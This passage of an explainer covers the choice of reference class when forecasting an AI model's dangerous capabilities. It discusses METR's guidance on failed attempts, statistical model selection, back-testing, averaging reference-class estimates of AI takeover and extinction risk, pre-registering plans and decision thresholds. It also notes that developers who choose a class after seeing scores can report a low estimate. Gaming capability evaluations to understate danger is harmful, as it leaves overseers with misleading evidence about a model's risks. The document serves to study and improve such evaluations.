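2. Look at the easy tasks. Success rates should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest, so failures on easy tasks are a warning sign.
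3. Compare basic skills with those of earlier models. A new model should be at least as good at following instructions and using its tools.
4. Read the records of the failed attempts. Some failures are "spurious", such as a refusal, a crashed tool or a prompt that cut off the instructions. Others reflect real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept.

METR recommends fixing spurious failures and rerunning the task, or counting the task as solved. It calls its guidelines informed guesses and had not tested whether failures divide into spurious and real ones. Running the reference model also tests only the common set-up, and a new model may need different prompts or tools to do its best.

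In the example, if two of the 18 failures were spurious and the model solved those tasks on a second run, its score would be 4 of 20 and the broad class would give 23.2%. The developer would then need safeguards whichever class it used. If all 18 failures look real, the developer can run more tasks. If the model solved 10 of 100, the broad class would give 11.7% and the narrow one 17.8%, both below the limit.

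### Treating the choice as a statistical model

Edward Cheng's proposal for choosing a reference class comes from the law, where each side picks the class that helps its case. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) gives the example of a woman with cancer who sues over a chemical spill. She compares herself with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer, to make her risk without the spill look small. The defendant points out that she smokes, which makes that risk look larger.

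Cheng compares this to fitting a curve. A very narrow class is like a curve that bends to pass through every point, because it treats accidents in the data as real differences. A very broad class is like a straight line through curved data. Statisticians have criteria that reward a good fit and penalise complexity, and Cheng argues that courts can use them to compare classes. A common one is Akaike's information criterion:

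AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates fitted and L is the probability of the actual results under those rates. A lower score is better. Suppose the five families had each attempted 20 tasks and solved 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of them, respectively.

| Classes | k | −2 ln L | AIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five families together | 1 | 122.2 | 124.2 |
| Two weakest, three strongest | 2 | 114.6 | 118.6 |
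| Every family separate | 5 | 112.1 | 122.1 |

The criterion selects two classes, which supports the colleague. But if each family had attempted 200 tasks with the same success rates, it would select five separate classes, leaving the new model without a class. The calculation measures how well the fitted rates would predict further tasks for the same families, but the developer wants to predict how a new family will perform.

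The penalty also doesn't account for the developer having seen the scores before dividing the families. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, suggests identifying the features relevant to the outcome, then using the class of cases that share all of them with the target. Franklin adds that the problem remains unsolved if this class is too small and broader classes give conflicting estimates.

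Finding the relevant features is difficult with only five families. If three of them share a feature unrelated to ability, there is a one in ten chance that those three are the strongest. If the developer looked at ten independent features of this kind, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was shared by exactly the three strongest families.

Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best class. But a court only has to decide which side's class is better. A developer working alone has no opponent to propose a rival class, though a regulator or an outside evaluator could.

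### Leaving out a family or a generation

Franklin also points to cross-validation, in which a forecaster leaves out some of the data and tries to predict it from the rest. In the example, the developer can predict each family's success rate from the average of the other families in its class. The typical error (root mean square) is 17.7 percentage points with one broad class and 11.4 with two classes. This is a suitable test because each family's success rate is predicted without using that family's own data.

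But most of the left-out families fall between other families in capability, while a target model is often expected to surpass them all. For the strongest family, the broad class predicts 25% and the narrow class predicts 35%, but the true rate is 50%. A fairer test leaves out a generation and all later ones.

Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next group's scores. They then added that group to the data and repeated. Some methods predicted scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the Elo rating (based on users' votes between pairs of answers) or the main component of the model's benchmark scores. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

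| Starting from | Direct | Through Elo rating | Through main component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

When predicting all 38 models rather than only the frontier, compute alone had an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date alone. The best reference class can therefore depend on whether the target is a typical model or a leading one. The frontier results rest on few models, and some test periods lasted only two months. The best of six methods will also tend to look better than it is, because ranking first depends partly on luck.

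In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo ratings to forecast that the best scores in January 2026 would be 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. At the end of 2025, the best scores were 80.9% and 82%. The 16-point miss on Cybench was well above the back-test error of 9.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not allow for the new reasoning models, which compute for longer before answering.

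A back-test also gives better evidence about model families that resemble the earlier ones. *ModelLens* (2026) removed all modern model families from the training data of a system that recommends models for particular tasks, then tested it on them. For two families with profiles like those of older models, Yi and Granite, the system's rankings were almost as good as if it had seen them. Success on such families is little evidence of how well a method will work on a model built in a new way.

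Even a small sample of the new model's own results helps a great deal. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), the best method predicted scores on ordinary benchmarks from 10% of the questions, with a typical error of 1.9 points for models from families that were not used to fit it.

### Averaging over the classes

The developer could average the estimates instead of choosing between them. The simple average of 16.4% and 29.1% is 22.8%, which is above the limit. But the new model's result fits the broad class much better. If the model's rate were equally likely to match that of any family in the class, it would solve exactly two tasks 9.1% of the time under the broad class and 1.0% under the narrow one. By Bayes' theorem, a developer that began with equal confidence in the two classes should now give the broad one a weight of about 0.9. The weighted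 average is about 18%, which is below the limit.

The average would reach 20% only if the developer had been at least 77% confident in the narrow class before the test. Averaging therefore replaces a dispute about classes with one about starting weights, which may be easier to settle because people can state their weights and see how they affect the average.

Averaging is much harder when the estimates are orders of magnitude apart. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the risk that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. The table shows the average for each class over 50 years.

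| Reference class | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% |
| Incidents with current AI systems, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Extinctions of other species after a more capable species appeared | 6.7% |

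Individual estimates within these classes range from zero to 67%. Freitas-Groff's overall weighted average is 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.032% with the geometric mean, more than 100 times lower.

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates and the geometric mean on the lowest. For the top and bottom rows alone, the arithmetic mean is about 3.4% and the geometric mean is 0.19%. Adding a third class with an estimate of 0.00001% would reduce the arithmetic mean by a third, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.007%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest value. If the weights are probabilities that each class is the right one, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. The choice hardly matters for the developer's two estimates, whose geometric mean is 21.8%.

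The figures also depend on what counts as a member of the class. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate for inventions comes from a prior equivalent to adding one invention and half an extinction to the record. If seven inventions count as threatening, the estimated risk is 0.5/8, or about 6%. If 80 do, it is 0.6%.

Freitas-Groff set the weights by judgement and gave less weight to classes that largely repeat one another. Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering with a different class. Freitas-Groff replies that the spread of estimates is still informative, and that readers can see which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. This is a good reason to publish the whole table, but a weaker reason to use its average. The developer's original five estimates ranged from 23 to 54 solved tasks and averaged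 38. Readers who saw only the average would miss the one estimate above the developer's security threshold of 50.

### Choosing before the results are in

A developer that picks the reference class after the test can report the lowest estimate, and having more classes to choose from makes a low estimate easier to find. If five independent estimates each had a 50% chance of falling below the limit, at least one would fall below it 97% of the time.

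The remedy is to write down the class, the formula and the test set-up before anyone sees a score. The plan should also include a rule for results that don't fit, since otherwise the developer would have to keep a class that the test has shown to be wrong. For example, the rule could be that staff check the elicitation and then move to the next broader class if the result has less than a 5% chance at the rate of every family in the class. A useful safeguard from METR's guidelines is that researchers should never use their discretion over excluding or repeating runs to lower the total score.

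Writing the plan early keeps staff from choosing a reference class based on the new model's score. But they already know how earlier models did, so they could still choose a class that they expect to give a low estimate. An outside evaluator could check for this by calculating the estimate under other plausible classes.

### Reasoning from causes

Some forecasters would rather work out what a task requires than look for similar cases. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already partly do, but argues that past scores are a poor guide for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 list of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics, so someone extending its trends would have missed both.

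Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, or 10^24 over the billion seconds to age 30. The largest training runs have already passed that amount, but AI still lacks an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one will take a total of between the computation spent so far (about 10^30 operations at most) and 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If every tenfold step in that range is equally likely to be enough, and the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding one by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

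This calculation doesn't need any trend in AI scores, but it has its own reference class problem. The brain is a class with one member, and treating every tenfold step as equally likely is a choice about how to divide the possibilities. Roth and Tolbert argue that a theory of how something works can justify a choice of class, but someone still has to validate the theory on data, and several theories may fit the data equally well. Judgements of difficulty can also be too high or too low, as the Cybench and FrontierMath forecasts showed.

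Erdil's argument is strongest where the record contains only failures. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so its results gave no trend to extend to GPT-6 Astra. Here, a developer can combine the two approaches by dividing the attack into stages and using a reference class for each. Suppose an attack has four stages, and earlier models complete them 90%, 80%, 70% and 50% of the time when testers start them at that stage. If the stages are independent, a similar model would complete the whole attack 25% of the time. If the developer expects its new training method to raise the success rate on the last stage to 90%, the forecast becomes 45%. The expected improvement is still a guess, but the developer can test it on a small model before training the large one.

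### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

The developer can make two mistakes. It can miss a danger by leaving a model with a true success rate above 20% without safeguards, or it can raise a false alarm by adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. If a missed danger costs M and a false alarm costs F, acting has the lower expected cost when the chance of danger is greater than

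F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is as bad as acting needlessly, the developer should act when the chance of danger is above 50%. If missing a danger is nine times as bad, it should act above 10%. The table applies this rule to the broad class of five families, using the beta prior with the same mean and variance.

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Act if the chance of danger is above | Tasks solved (of 20) that call for action | Estimate at that score |
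| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 4 or more | 23.2% |
| 3 times | 25% | 2 or more | 16.4% |
| 9 times | 10% | 1 or more | 13.1% |
| 99 times | 1% | Any score, even 0 | 9.7% |

The estimate for a model that solved two tasks is 16.4% in every row, and only the developer's threshold for acting changes. Keeping the estimate separate from the threshold prevents people from adding the same margin several times. If the testers, the security team and the board each added five percentage points to be safe, 16.4% would become 31.4%, and nobody could tell how much of that came from evidence. Someone who weighs false alarms and missed dangers differently, such as a regulator, can also reuse an estimate that has no margin built in.

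The choice of class can matter less when one kind of error is worse than the other. After two solved tasks, the chance that the true rate is above 20% is about 27% with the broad class and 94% with the narrow one. If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the two classes lead to opposite decisions. But if a missed danger is at least three times as bad, the developer should add safeguards under either class.

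False alarms still matter because safeguards can delay a release by weeks, and staff may stop taking warnings seriously if most turn out to be wrong. In the bottom row of the table, the developer would add safeguards whatever the model scored on the 20 tasks. It would need a longer test to show that a model was safe enough to release without safeguards.
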